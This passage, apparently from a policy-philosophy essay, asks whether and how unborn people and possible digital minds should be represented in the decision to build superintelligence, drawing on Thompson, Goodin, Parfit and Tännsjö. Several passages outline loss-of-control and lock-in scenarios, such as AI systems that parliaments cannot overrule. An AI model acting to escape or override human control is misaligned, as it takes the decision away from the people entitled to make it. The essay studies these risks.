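# Representing Future Generations in Deliberation over Superintelligence

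## Background: the decision about superintelligence and the people absent from it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Several leading AI companies say they intend to build one. Living people are now deciding whether the companies should, when, and who may stop them, and the result would affect everyone who comes after. People not yet born may outnumber the living many times over, but they cannot vote, petition or testify. A proxy is a person, office, legal clause or procedure that speaks for people who cannot speak for themselves, as parents do for infants. Some governments, including those of Hungary and Wales, have appointed officials to speak for future generations, usually on environmental or public planning matters.

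People use the word "superintelligence" to mean different things. The background note to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public appeal organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release for the appeal, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires only "most cognitive tasks". A system that outperformed everyone at two thirds of such tasks would meet the press release's definition but not the background note's, so a prohibition could take effect years earlier under the press release's wording. US President Donald Trump has also adopted "Super Intelligence" as another name for AI in general, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI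 Race Grow* noted, so a politician's remark about superintelligence may concern the chatbots already on sale.

### The four options

The collective decision is whether to build superintelligence soon, delay it, allow it on certain conditions, or permanently refuse to build it. Each option has defenders, though most of their views are more complicated than these four categories.

Among governments, the United States is closest to the position that superintelligence should be built soon. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his country was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there. He also rejected any international scheme to govern the technology. This policy favors speed, whether or not its goal is superintelligence in the strict sense.

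The case for delay has come partly from inside the industry. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, staff from several rival AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for "pacing" development. They wanted the world to be able to slow development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, went further. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) reports that he urged governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, until researchers have made it safe.

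Türk proposes a delay that would last until someone has shown that superintelligence is safe, which is similar to permitting it on conditions. Unlike a delay with a fixed end date, this one could last forever, because safety might never be shown. The Statement on Superintelligence has the same structure, and its signatories interpret it differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be a power humans could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, nobody can ever satisfy a test of control, and the conditional prohibition he signed is permanent. Separately from the Statement, the US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has called for a ban on superintelligence and attached no condition to it, at least in the remarks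 that Common Dreams quoted.

### Why the choice may be irreversible in both directions

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams. Estimates like his are judgments, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. But extinction would leave no later generation to repair the damage.

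Extinction is the extreme case of lock-in, a state of affairs that later generations can no longer change. Humanity could survive and still be locked in if it lost control of its AI systems, or if a small group used them to entrench its rule.

A decision not to build superintelligence could also become hard to reverse. An effective ban would need most countries to agree to it and some way to check what powerful computer chips are doing. Brakel asks governments to invest in that checking technology now. Such agreements are difficult to reach, and governments may be reluctant to reopen one. The engineers who know how to build the banned systems would retire. People who had grown up without superintelligence might see no need to reconsider the ban, and the agency enforcing it would have strong reasons to keep it in place. If superintelligence would have given later people much longer or better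 lives, a ban that nobody could lift would be a permanent loss of prospects, and so would fall under the definition of existential risk.

The two dangers are still unequal because people living under a ban could repeal it, however unlikely that seems, while extinction is permanent. How much this difference favours caution depends on how long political institutions can maintain a ban, and nobody has good evidence about that over centuries.

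Waiting also permanently harms some people. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres observed that penicillin took decades to reach the villages that needed it most, and that AI could compress decades of development into years. He was arguing for sharing AI widely, not for building superintelligence, but his point about delay also applies to superintelligence, because anyone who dies of a disease it would later have cured gets nothing from its arrival.

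### Three groups under one name

"Future generations" runs together people whose situations differ a good deal.

1. **Living children.** They exist, they have interests now, and the older ones can say what they want. They will also live with the decision for longer than the adults who make it.
2. **People who will be born whatever is decided.** The clearest case is a child conceived before the decision and born after it.
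3. **People who will exist only if the decision goes one way.** If superintelligence ends in extinction, nobody born afterwards exists. If it leads to a much larger population, many people exist who otherwise would not have.

The middle group is smaller than it looks. A decision of this size would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. Within a few decades, probably hardly anyone being born would have been born under all four options. There will be people alive in 2080 under any option that avoids extinction, but who they are will depend on the option. Philosophers call the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. A choice that changes who is born seems to wrong nobody, since those born would otherwise not have existed.

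Ethicists disagree about which of these people count. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Writers on the timing of AI often narrow this to people alive now. On the impersonal view, possible future lives count too, including those that would exist only if we made a particular choice.

An appeal to build superintelligence quickly "for the next generation" may be a strong argument if it refers to a sick eight-year-old, who could live to benefit from new medicine or die waiting for it. But if it refers to everyone who might live over the next ten thousand years, a few years' wait matters little compared with whether humanity survives. Someone who switches from the child to the distant future partway through an argument can seem to have proved much more than they have, and people arguing for caution can make the same mistake.

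### Who is consulted now

The Statement on Superintelligence is the most prominent attempt so far to specify whose agreement the decision needs. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates its launch to 22 October 2025, although the institute's site dates the press release to March 2026. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and it has "strong public buy-in". One copy of the signature page shows 71,390 names, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) counts more than 133,000.

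The Statement therefore has two tests, and living people judge both. It does not mention children or the unborn. The safety test could still protect them from catastrophe, and the background note lists extinction as a concern, but the test does not address whether later people would want the world that a safe, controllable superintelligence produced. The text also does not specify who would certify the scientific consensus, or whether buy-in means an opinion poll, a referendum or an act of parliament. If scientists and the public were both satisfied in 2030, the prohibition would end without anyone having spoken for those who would live longest with the result. If each generation instead stayed wary out of habit, the prohibition could continue indefinitely, because the Statement sets no date for reviewing it.

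In the US poll that the institute released with the Statement, 64% of respondents said that developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether this was acceptable and that "we did", but the poll sampled only the living population of one country. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which also goes beyond the data, because the 95% who did not support the status quo include people who want light regulation or have no opinion.

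Some researchers think a poll is not enough. Rost cites an argument that developing superintelligence without explicit consent from the whole of humanity is an impermissible imposition, and notes that Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026. "The whole of humanity" could include people who do not exist yet, but nobody could ever get their explicit consent.

The United Nations works through states. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,000 participants from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and the organisers expected no concrete decisions from it. It meets once a year for up to two days, and the next meeting is in New York in 2027, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*.

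Guterres opened the Dialogue by charging that someone is running an experiment on "our own societies — without a plan and without consent". He meant the consent of living societies and of nations. He said most countries had had no say in decisions that would shape their futures, and the remedy he described was a seat for each of the 193 member states. He discussed children as users who need protection, and proposed a pledge under which companies would prove a system safe before children can access it, stop it from producing sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a human being.

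Guterres said in the speech that people alive today may be "the last generation able to set the terms" for how humans and machines live together, having already warned that some lines, once crossed, "cannot be uncrossed". If he is right about this lock-in, everyone born later will live under terms they had no part in setting, which is a very strong reason to represent them. Guterres used the point to urge living governments to hurry, but did not propose that anyone speak for later generations. He traced the Dialogue's mandate to the Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in 2024, and to its digital annex, but did not mention its other annex, a Declaration on Future Generations. The ministers in the room answer to people who are alive, although a meeting of 193 governments could be said to speak for the future, since states outlive their citizens and often sign treaties that bind their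 successors.

Governments said much more about AI in the months that followed. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about it at that autumn's General Assembly, up from three in 2017. Finland and Norway brought together 22 leaders who, on 21 September, called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to explore a new institution. The institution would set standards, enable verification, and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States and China were not among the signatories. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the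 Security Council on 23 September.

In November a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, ended with a call for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December 2026, wanted states to finish the framework within a year. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that he spoke there of "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", meaning a transfer from states to a small number of companies and people. He was therefore describing a loss of power by governments that exist today.

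Even present-day states agree on little about how to govern AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that on 25 November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions; CNews reports 42 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected. The sponsors wanted developing countries to have wider access to the technology and wanted to prevent a few firms and states from monopolizing it. The full Assembly was due to take up the text in December. The dispute was about how much of the technology each of today's countries should get, so a representative of future generations would have had no obvious side in it.

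Should people who are not yet born be represented in the decision about superintelligence, and if so, would their representatives favor caution or development? Agreeing to represent them does not settle which side their representatives would take. A proxy for everyone who might ever live could oppose building superintelligence because it might cause extinction, or support building it because it might protect humanity from other catastrophes. A proxy charged with keeping later generations free to choose might object equally to a hurried launch and to a ban that could not be repealed.

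## Whether people not yet born have a claim to a say

The usual argument for giving the unborn a say takes four lines.

1. Everyone whose interests a decision seriously affects should have a say in it.
2. The decision about superintelligence seriously affects the interests of people not yet born.
3. People not yet born cannot speak for themselves.
4. So someone should speak for them.

The case for giving future people a say starts from a form of the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Political theorists use the principle to work out who belongs in an electorate, which voting cannot settle because any vote needs an electorate first. Fung and Gray (2024) note in *The All-Affected Principle* that many people like the principle for its simplicity. Lawrence and Reder (2025) draw on it to support proxies for future generations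 in international bodies.

Almost the same premises can also support an argument against the all-affected principle. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007), the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö set out an argument that he thought other theorists took for granted: everyone whom a decision affects should take part in it, our decisions affect future people, and nobody can include future people, so the principle is wrong or at least utopian. He then defended the principle by denying that political decisions affect distant future people at all, a seemingly absurd claim that he derived from the non-identity problem. If he is right, the argument for a proxy loses its premise that our decisions affect them.

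### Which people count as affected

In *Democratically Binding*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2011) defends a very broad version of the principle, which would include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. According to a 2021 summary of his "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives", he thinks it incoherent to include only the people a decision actually affects, because they would have to be identified before the decision was made, yet who they are depends on what is decided.

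Who is alive in 2100 will depend on what governments decide about superintelligence, so nobody could seat representatives for "the people this decision will affect" until the decision had been made.

Goodin concludes that, on his version, virtually everyone everywhere would ideally vote on virtually everything. He concedes that this is impossible and suggests instead that international law compensate outsiders for harm. That could work in his example of a fishing quota, which binds one country's fishermen but affects foreign ones too. But compensation could not replace a say beforehand if the harm were extinction, which leaves nobody to compensate, or if people were born into a permanent dictatorship and had no court to go to.

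Goodin calls the unborn "ontologically disenfranchised", since they could vote only by travelling back in time. He argues that the affected-interests principle is about interests, and that giving people votes is just the usual way to protect those interests, because people tend to be the best judges of their own. Where they are not, as with an underage heir, we appoint a guardian. A guardian has to know what is good for the ward and be willing to act on it, even when that requires some sacrifice. Parents mostly meet both conditions for their children, but it is harder to name anyone who could meet them for a person born in 2300.

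Campos (2020) uses the word "representation" more strictly in *Representing the Future*. He holds that future persons cannot be politically represented, although decision-makers can still take their interests into account. The disagreement is smaller than it looks for the decision about superintelligence, because both writers' views require someone taking part to weigh what the unborn stand to gain or lose, and neither requires the unborn to vote.

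### Affected by a decision, or bound by it

Some theorists think that being affected by a decision is not enough to give someone a claim to a say in it. Under the rival all-subjected principle, people should have a say in the laws they are subject to, which some writers take to mean the laws the state can force them to obey. On that reading, a foreign fisherman affected by another country's quota would have no claim, because the quota does not bind him.

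In *Representing Future Generations*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2010) argues that even this narrower principle creates a problem about the unborn. In a democracy, citizens bound by laws should have a voice in making them, but future citizens will be bound by laws they had no chance to influence. One reply is that they can repeal those laws. A statute from 1950 binds people today only because every parliament since has left it standing. Thompson answers that many laws have irreversible effects, so repeal comes too late. This is a good answer, but it appeals to how laws affect people rather than to whom they bind, so it returns him to the all-affected principle.

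The coercion test gives odd results when applied to superintelligence. People born under a ban would have a claim to have been heard, because the ban is a law that would bind them. But people born after a launch would have no such claim, even if the launch had changed their lives far more, because a company that launches a superintelligence isn't commanding anyone. They would have a claim only if the superintelligence, or whoever controlled it, ended up ruling them. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) also find, on general grounds, that even the best account of subjection has serious difficulties. They suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected one.

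In *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, Ludvig Beckman (2023) denies that democratic legitimacy always requires including future generations. He separates two things that legitimacy may require: that people can take part in decisions about law and policy, and that they can determine the rules that structure their political system. The distinction is useful here even if one rejects his conclusion. Someone born in 2080 has little reason to complain about missing an ordinary vote in 2030, so long as the people of 2080 can still change the rules they live under. They would lose that ability if the launch of a superintelligence let a small group entrench its power. They would normally keep it under a ban on superintelligence, though perhaps not if the ban had its own permanent enforcement agency.

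### What anyone can know about their interests

Thompson also responds to three reasons for discounting future generations. One is that later people will be richer and will inherit our knowledge, so they can look after themselves. He replies that inherited knowledge does not compensate for large irreversible harm. This reply applies to a launch that goes badly, but it is much weaker against someone who wants to build superintelligence because they think it would be the most valuable inheritance ever left.

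A second reason is that justice for today's poor comes first. Thompson thinks this separates foreign and future people too sharply. The further ahead one looks, the less sense it makes to trace a future citizen to one present country. So a proxy whom one government appointed to speak for "our" descendants in the 2200s would in effect speak for much of the world.

The third is uncertainty. We do not know whether people centuries from now will want national parks or need renewable fuels. Thompson allows that this defeats any attempt to promote their welfare across the board, but says we can still be confident that they will not want toxic chemicals or chronic disease, and that they will need some way of deciding things together. Similarly, a proxy in the debate on superintelligence could be fairly sure that people in 2150 would want to be able to change course, even without knowing whether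 they would enjoy living alongside superintelligent systems.

Even so, a proxy is unnecessary if living voters already look after the future. Thompson doubts that they do, because people prefer the near to the distant, representatives answer to existing constituents, and politicians want results within their short terms. He adds that modern democracies tend to favour the old over the young. Love for one's children and grandchildren corrects some of this, but many policies have their largest effects a century or more ahead, when such ties are weak.

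### The non-identity problem

The argument so far assumes that a decision can be good or bad for people who do not exist yet. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic reason for doubting this in "The Non-Identity Problem", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Policies affect who has children and when, so Parfit judged that after three centuries a community might contain nobody who would have been born under a different economic policy. Superintelligence would presumably disrupt people's lives faster than most economic policies do.

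Tännsjö applies this to the all-affected principle. Beyond the next few generations, almost everyone's existence depends on how a major decision goes, and he thinks the decision would not much affect the rare exceptions, who would live in very isolated places. Actual people, who will exist given what we choose, owe their existence to the choice, so it does not make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Merely possible people, who would have existed had we chosen otherwise, never exist, so nothing happens to them.

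The timing of superintelligence may determine who is born, so people born later may be unable to say that the choice made them worse off. Suppose the choice is between launching in 2030 and waiting until 2050, and a 2030 launch leads to a world that a few people control permanently. A woman born there in 2090 has enough to eat and a life she is glad to have, but no political power and no prospect of any. She may hate the regime and think that her great-grandparents behaved disgracefully, but she cannot say that they made her worse off, because she would not have been born if they had waited. If they do wait, a man born in 2045 may die young of a disease that an earlier superintelligence might have cured. He cannot say that the delay made him worse off either, if it led his parents to meet. A person born after a successful launch owes it both her existence and her good fortune, and after an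 extinction there would be nobody to complain.

According to Tännsjö, the only people likely to protest are those whose lives are so miserable that it would have been better not to live them. He resists saying that we affected even these people for the worse, since they would otherwise never have existed.

A proxy who spoke only for the future people who will in fact exist would approve any policy. Tännsjö imagines one policy that leads to ten billion very happy people and another that leads to eleven billion different people with lives barely worth living. Whichever policy we choose, the proxy would report that the people it represents are content. The proxy would also be useless on extinction. Suppose launching a superintelligence in 2030 carries an even chance of killing everyone. If the launch goes well, the people the proxy represents will be grateful for it, and if it goes badly, there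 will be no one to represent. Either way, the proxy would have no complaint to report, even if the risk were 99%.

This is a more damaging form of the circularity that Goodin found in the narrow version of the all-affected principle. If the decision determines who the constituents are, they cannot be a check on it. Thompson runs into the same problem when he considers basing justice between generations on a hypothetical agreement. He says it is incoherent to include as parties people who will not exist if the agreement is concluded.

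Extinction would wrong the people it killed, and a proxy for living children could object on their behalf. But this objection would be just as strong if humanity had only one more generation to come. A blogger compares two worlds without the killing in *against person affecting views* (2009). In one, everyone alive is sterilised, and people are unhappy but live out tolerable lives, after which there is nobody. In the other, everyone alive goes through an equivalent hardship and a utopia follows. If only effects on particular people matter, and only the living can be worse off, the two worlds are about equally good, which most people will find hard to accept.

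### Replies to the problem

Few philosophers conclude that choices of this kind cannot be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* treats that conclusion as plainly mistaken and looks for the flaw in the reasoning. Parfit did not want anyone to worry less about the remote effects of policy. In a 1983 passage that appears in *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology*, he admitted that he would be "tempted to suppress the argument".

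One reply is that a proxy should speak for whoever turns out to live in the future. Tännsjö reports hearing it repeatedly at conferences, with nuclear waste as the example. The argument is that policy on waste does not depend on who will live near it, since anyone who does will want it kept safe. Tännsjö calls this fallacious. Each person who lives near the waste and has a worthwhile life owes that life to the careless policy, and he does not see how they can share an interest that none of them has individually.

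Tännsjö's objection is less damaging than he suggests. Officials routinely protect whoever fits a general description. A building inspector protects the occupants of a tower in 2060 without knowing who they will be, and would not change the report on learning that a safer design would have attracted different tenants. A proxy could likewise ask how well the people of 2090 would live under each option and prefer the one whose people would live better, even though they would be different people. Tännsjö could still say that this is moral judgment, not representation, because the proxy applies a standard instead of passing on a constituent's wishes. He would be right that "representation" is the wrong word, but such a proxy could at least object to the permanent dictatorship, which a proxy for actual people could not.

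In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit distinguishes choices that change who exists from choices that also change how many people exist, and says that the second kind raise the hardest questions. Launching superintelligence in 2030 or in 2050 might lead to populations of similar size, in which case we can compare how people fare under each choice. We can't make that comparison if one choice leads to extinction, because it leaves no future people to compare.

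Another reply, which Tännsjö attributes to some philosophers, is that we harm people by bringing them into existence below a certain floor, even if their lives are worth living. If the floor included some political freedom, the woman born in 2090 would have a complaint after all. *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (Pummer, 2024) also keeps the idea that reasons must come from the points of view of particular individuals, and revises the person-affecting view to meet the non-identity problem. But a floor protects people only against lives below it. An empty future contains no such lives, so a proxy charged only with upholding the floor might even prefer extinction to a future in which some people fell below it.

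A proxy for future generations can count extinction as a loss in itself only by considering something besides the complaints of people who will exist. Thompson wants living citizens to act as trustees of the democratic process, so that later citizens keep control of their collective decisions. A trustee could oppose extinction because it would end that process, without adding up any unborn lives, though one might ask why the process matters if nobody is there to miss it. The more common approach is to adopt the impersonal view and count possible lives. Under the narrow person-affecting principle that Parfit examines, the existence of more people with lives worth living cannot be better in itself. Under the impersonal view it can be, and extinction is a loss as large as all the good lives it prevents.

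### Whether the unborn would always outvote the living

Counting possible lives raises a worry about democracy again. About 130 million babies are born each year. At that rate, as many people will be born over the next 63 years or so as are now alive, and those born over the next thousand years would outnumber the living by roughly sixteen to one. If each of them had a vote today, cast by a proxy, the living would lose every decision on which the unborn agreed.

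Possible people would often disagree because different people would exist in different futures. Those who would exist only after an early launch of superintelligence would vote for it, while those who would exist only if it were delayed would vote to wait. If each person has one vote, the option with the larger population wins regardless of how good its people's lives would be. In Tännsjö's example, eleven billion people with lives barely worth living outvote ten billion who would be very happy.

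A natural repair is to weight each vote by what the voter has at stake. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss this as one of several ways of weighting votes. Each possible person gets two numbers, *w*(A) and *w*(B), for how good their life would be under options A and B, with zero for never existing. Their vote goes to the option with the higher number and weighs as much as the gap between the two. The weighted votes for A minus those for B then equal the sum of *w*(A) − *w*(B) over everybody, which is the total welfare in A minus the total welfare in B. The option with more total welfare therefore always wins, and Tännsjö notes that democratic institutions would then work in accordance with total utilitarianism, the theory that we should bring about the largest sum of wellbeing.

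If a very happy life counts for 80 units of voting weight and a life barely worth living counts for 1, ten billion very happy people hold 800 billion units and easily outvote 11 billion people whose lives are barely worth living, who hold 11 billion. But a trillion people with such lives would hold 1,000 billion units and win. This is an instance of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any large and very happy population, some much larger population with lives barely worth living counts as better. The trillion's proxies would also outvote the living, even if the living had a great deal to lose.

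All of this depends on scoring non-existence at zero and comparing it with a life. Many philosophers think this is a mistake, because never existing is not a condition that anyone is in, and so cannot be better or worse for them. If they are right, a person who would exist under only one option has nothing at stake. Only people who would exist whichever option is chosen have a vote, which here means the living and some children born soon. The unborn therefore have either overwhelming control of the decision or almost no part in it, depending on the disputed question of whether existing can be better for someone than never existing.

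Few people would accept an institution built on either result. Tännsjö traces the idea of proxies for posterity to the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren, who suggested reserving some seats in legislatures. Because the number of seats is fixed, they cannot swamp anyone, however many people are yet to be born. But fixing the number gives up the idea that influence should match what people have at stake. Swamping is therefore a strong objection to giving the unborn proportional votes but a weak one to giving them a spokesperson, who could have a seat, a right to object or only a right to be heard.

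Tännsjö is a total utilitarian who accepts the repugnant conclusion, but he still thinks that representing possible people stretches the idea of democracy too far. He recommends that voters deciding about the future try to find the morally right answer rather than register interests. On this view, democracy is useful because many people together are more likely to find that answer than one person alone. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this. If each voter has a 51% chance of being right and they vote independently, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98%.

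The theorem also implies that when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. If each voter has a 49% chance of being right, the majority of 10,001 is wrong about 98% of the time. On a question where the interests of the living and of later people diverge, the bias toward the present that Thompson describes could easily push voters below 50%. A spokesperson for the unborn would then be worth having to show voters what they were overlooking, and the non-identity problem does not affect that reason. The case for a spokesperson would no longer depend on the four-line argument. It would rest on the claim that living people owe the future a decent decision and are bad at making one unaided, even if no particular unborn person has a right to be heard.

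### Digital minds

The future people discussed so far have all been human. Some researchers expect that computer systems will one day have subjective experience, and call such systems digital minds. If they are right, today's decisions will affect these systems' interests, and the all-affected principle, as Goodin states it, is not restricted to one species. Someone who thinks only human interests justify a say needs a further argument.

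In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people about digital minds in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, and a 20% chance that someone would create one by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Most thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. If they are right, digital minds will still be future people when the main choices about superintelligence come up.

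Caviola and Saad asked respondents to suppose that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median estimate was that within five years digital minds would together have the welfare capacity, meaning the capacity to fare well or badly, of a billion humans. At today's rate, about 650 million human babies would be born in that time. A proxy who counted capacity for welfare would therefore give new software more weight than newborn humans almost at once, and the gap could widen quickly, since copying a program takes far less time than raising a child.

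Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already thought digital minds likely or important, so the numbers may be too high. A billion humans' worth of welfare capacity could mean a great deal of either happiness or suffering. Respondents disagreed about which to expect, though they leaned slightly toward a positive balance. Some pointed out that designers could build systems to flourish, while others feared neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training.

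For a proxy who counts possible lives, that disagreement could decide the matter. If digital lives will mostly be good, every year of delay postpones an enormous benefit, and a permanent refusal might prevent most of the good lives that could ever exist. If they will mostly be bad, the case for refusal is much stronger than when only humans count. Respondents were similarly divided on a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, again leaning slightly in favour.

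Counting digital minds as future people also changes how human extinction is assessed. Extinction would leave no future people if only humans counted, but an AI that wiped out humanity might leave behind billions of digital minds who were glad to exist and did not object to the launch that produced them. A proxy for whoever exists in the future could then report that its constituents were satisfied, even though humans had gone extinct. Anyone who wants a proxy to oppose human extinction itself would have to include that in its instructions, because concern for future people in general would not guarantee it.

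The non-identity problem is also more serious for digital minds. Developers, unlike parents, could choose what the minds they create will want, and could make minds that approved of almost any treatment. Their later contentment would be poor evidence that creating them was right.

The interests of digital minds could also conflict with those of humans in the same generation. Some respondents worried that monitoring and shutdown procedures, which protect people from dangerous AI, could harm digital minds. A proxy for both groups would have to choose between their interests.

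Unlike unborn humans, digital minds could speak for themselves soon after being created, and most respondents expected a sizable number to claim consciousness or ask for legal protection unprompted. But they also expected a minority of digital minds to deny being conscious, and a minority of systems that are not conscious to claim they are. Asking the systems would therefore not settle which of them the proxy should have counted.

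## Who authorises a spokesperson for the unborn, and what it is told to protect

If a government agreed that someone should speak for the unborn when it makes decisions about superintelligence, living people would have to choose that proxy and write its instructions on what to protect. The unborn could not object to the choice, and by the time any of them were old enough to do so, the proxy might be dead and the superintelligence decades old.

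### Authorisation beforehand, accountability afterwards

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin (1967) defined representing people, in *The Concept of Representation*, as making them present again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out two formal elements that she described. Authorisation is the process by which a representative gets the job, usually an election. Accountability is the ability of those represented to punish a representative who ignores their wishes, usually at the next election. Neither measures how well the representative behaves, so a lazy senator satisfies both if voters chose her and can remove her.

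People born in 2090 cannot choose a proxy now or remove one later. They will also disagree among themselves, both within and between generations (Blog of the APA, 2025). So a proxy cannot simply pass on what they want.

Without the two tests, a proxy's agreement can't be attributed to the people it speaks for. When Congress passes a law, we say the American people have acted through it. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey use this example in *Enfranchising the future* to distinguish representatives from guardians and advocates, whose acts we do not attribute to the people they look after. A proxy for the unborn is closer to a guardian. If it agreed to a launch in 2030 and the launch went badly, nobody could tell the people born afterwards that they had consented.

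Theorists have proposed several substitutes for election. Under one, from the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld, a representative is whoever the relevant audience recognises as standing in for a group. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, applies this to public bodies that speak for the unborn and identifies the relevant audience as the parliament or government that lets them into its decisions. He compares these bodies to proxy variables in statistics, which are measurable stand-ins for things that can't be measured. Recognition explains how a proxy gets a hearing, but not why anyone should believe it, since a dictator could recognise his own propagandist as the representative of future generations.

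*Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?* (2022) proposes a stricter test, that future people would accept the representative. It derives two criteria from this test, similarity to future people in knowledge and experience, and motivation to act for them, and concludes that communities already suffering from climate change fit best. Such a community is harder to find for superintelligence, since nobody has lived with one. People who have lived under a regime they could not remove would resemble those born after a bad launch, and people with incurable diseases would resemble those born under a ban, so the choice between these groups would largely determine the advice.

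Another substitute is to predict the verdict of later people. Baumann (2020), in *Representing future generations in the political process*, describes a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Every year, surveyors would ask people whether particular policies from 10, 20 or 30 years earlier had been mistakes. Traders would bet on what future surveys will find about current policies, and people debating those policies could cite the odds.

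This might work for pensions, but it would fail for superintelligence. Nobody would answer the survey after an extinction, so the odds would reflect only the futures in which someone survived to be asked. Baumann raises a second problem with the example of a world split between a Red and a Blue ideology, where one side is about to defeat the other for good. Whichever side wins, later people will share its ideology and approve of the outcome. A small group that used superintelligence to entrench itself could win approval in the same way, with the help of propaganda. Baumann suggests also measuring how well people live and whether they form their judgments freely, but somebody alive today would have to choose those measures.

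### Thompson's trustee of the democratic process

Thompson accepts that the unborn cannot have the powers of constituents, and he gives their proxy a smaller role. He calls democracy's bias toward the living "presentism" and thinks it is partly a virtue, because a government that must answer to living voters is less likely to sacrifice them to a zealot's plan for the distant future. This matters a great deal in arguments about superintelligence, where a promise of trillions of happy descendants could seem to justify almost any demand on people alive now.

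He also distinguishes presentism from ordinary short-sightedness. Young voters may support pensions because they will be old one day, so an appeal to their own interests can work. Such an appeal cannot work on behalf of people in 2150, because those who would make the sacrifice would not benefit from it.

Thompson proposes that the living act as trustees of the democratic process, protecting only later citizens' control over their collective decisions. Because trustees protect a process rather than particular individuals, the non-identity problem does not arise.

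The principle has two versions. Under the weaker one, we should leave later citizens at least as much capacity for collective decisions as we have. Thompson adapts this idea from John Locke's rule that someone who takes land must leave "enough and as good" for others. Under the stronger one, we should give later citizens as much control as we can without losing control of our own decisions.

If parliaments still meet in 2080 after a launch but cannot overrule the AI systems that run the economy and the army, that outcome fails even the weaker version, however rich everyone is. A moratorium that any later parliament could repeal by an ordinary vote satisfies both versions. Even if nobody launches anything, the stronger version would require us to reduce whatever control a few companies already have over the technology.

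Later citizens cannot punish the trustee, so Thompson makes it accountable to the requirements of its role. He thinks roles can change how people behave, and his model is the Roman tribune of the plebs, an official who defended the common people, could veto legislation and answered to nobody while in office. Thompson rejects reserved seats in parliament because their holders would have no real electorate and any number of seats would be arbitrary. He prefers an independent commission, which would have more expertise, or an assembly of ordinary citizens chosen more or less at random, who would more closely resemble the people they represent.

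Trusteeship presupposes a democratic process to protect, but the decision about superintelligence also involves governments that are not democratic. A trustee could still ask Beijing not to make its present system impossible to change, but trusteeship fits that case less naturally. Thompson says that an international trustee would eventually be necessary, but that UN members have always blocked proposals for a guardian of future generations.

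The other limit concerns autonomy. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey report the philosopher Anja Karnein's objection that promoting people's autonomy normally means respecting their preferences, not substituting our own judgment. People in 2150 might be delighted to leave every decision to a superintelligence. I think Thompson has a good reply...

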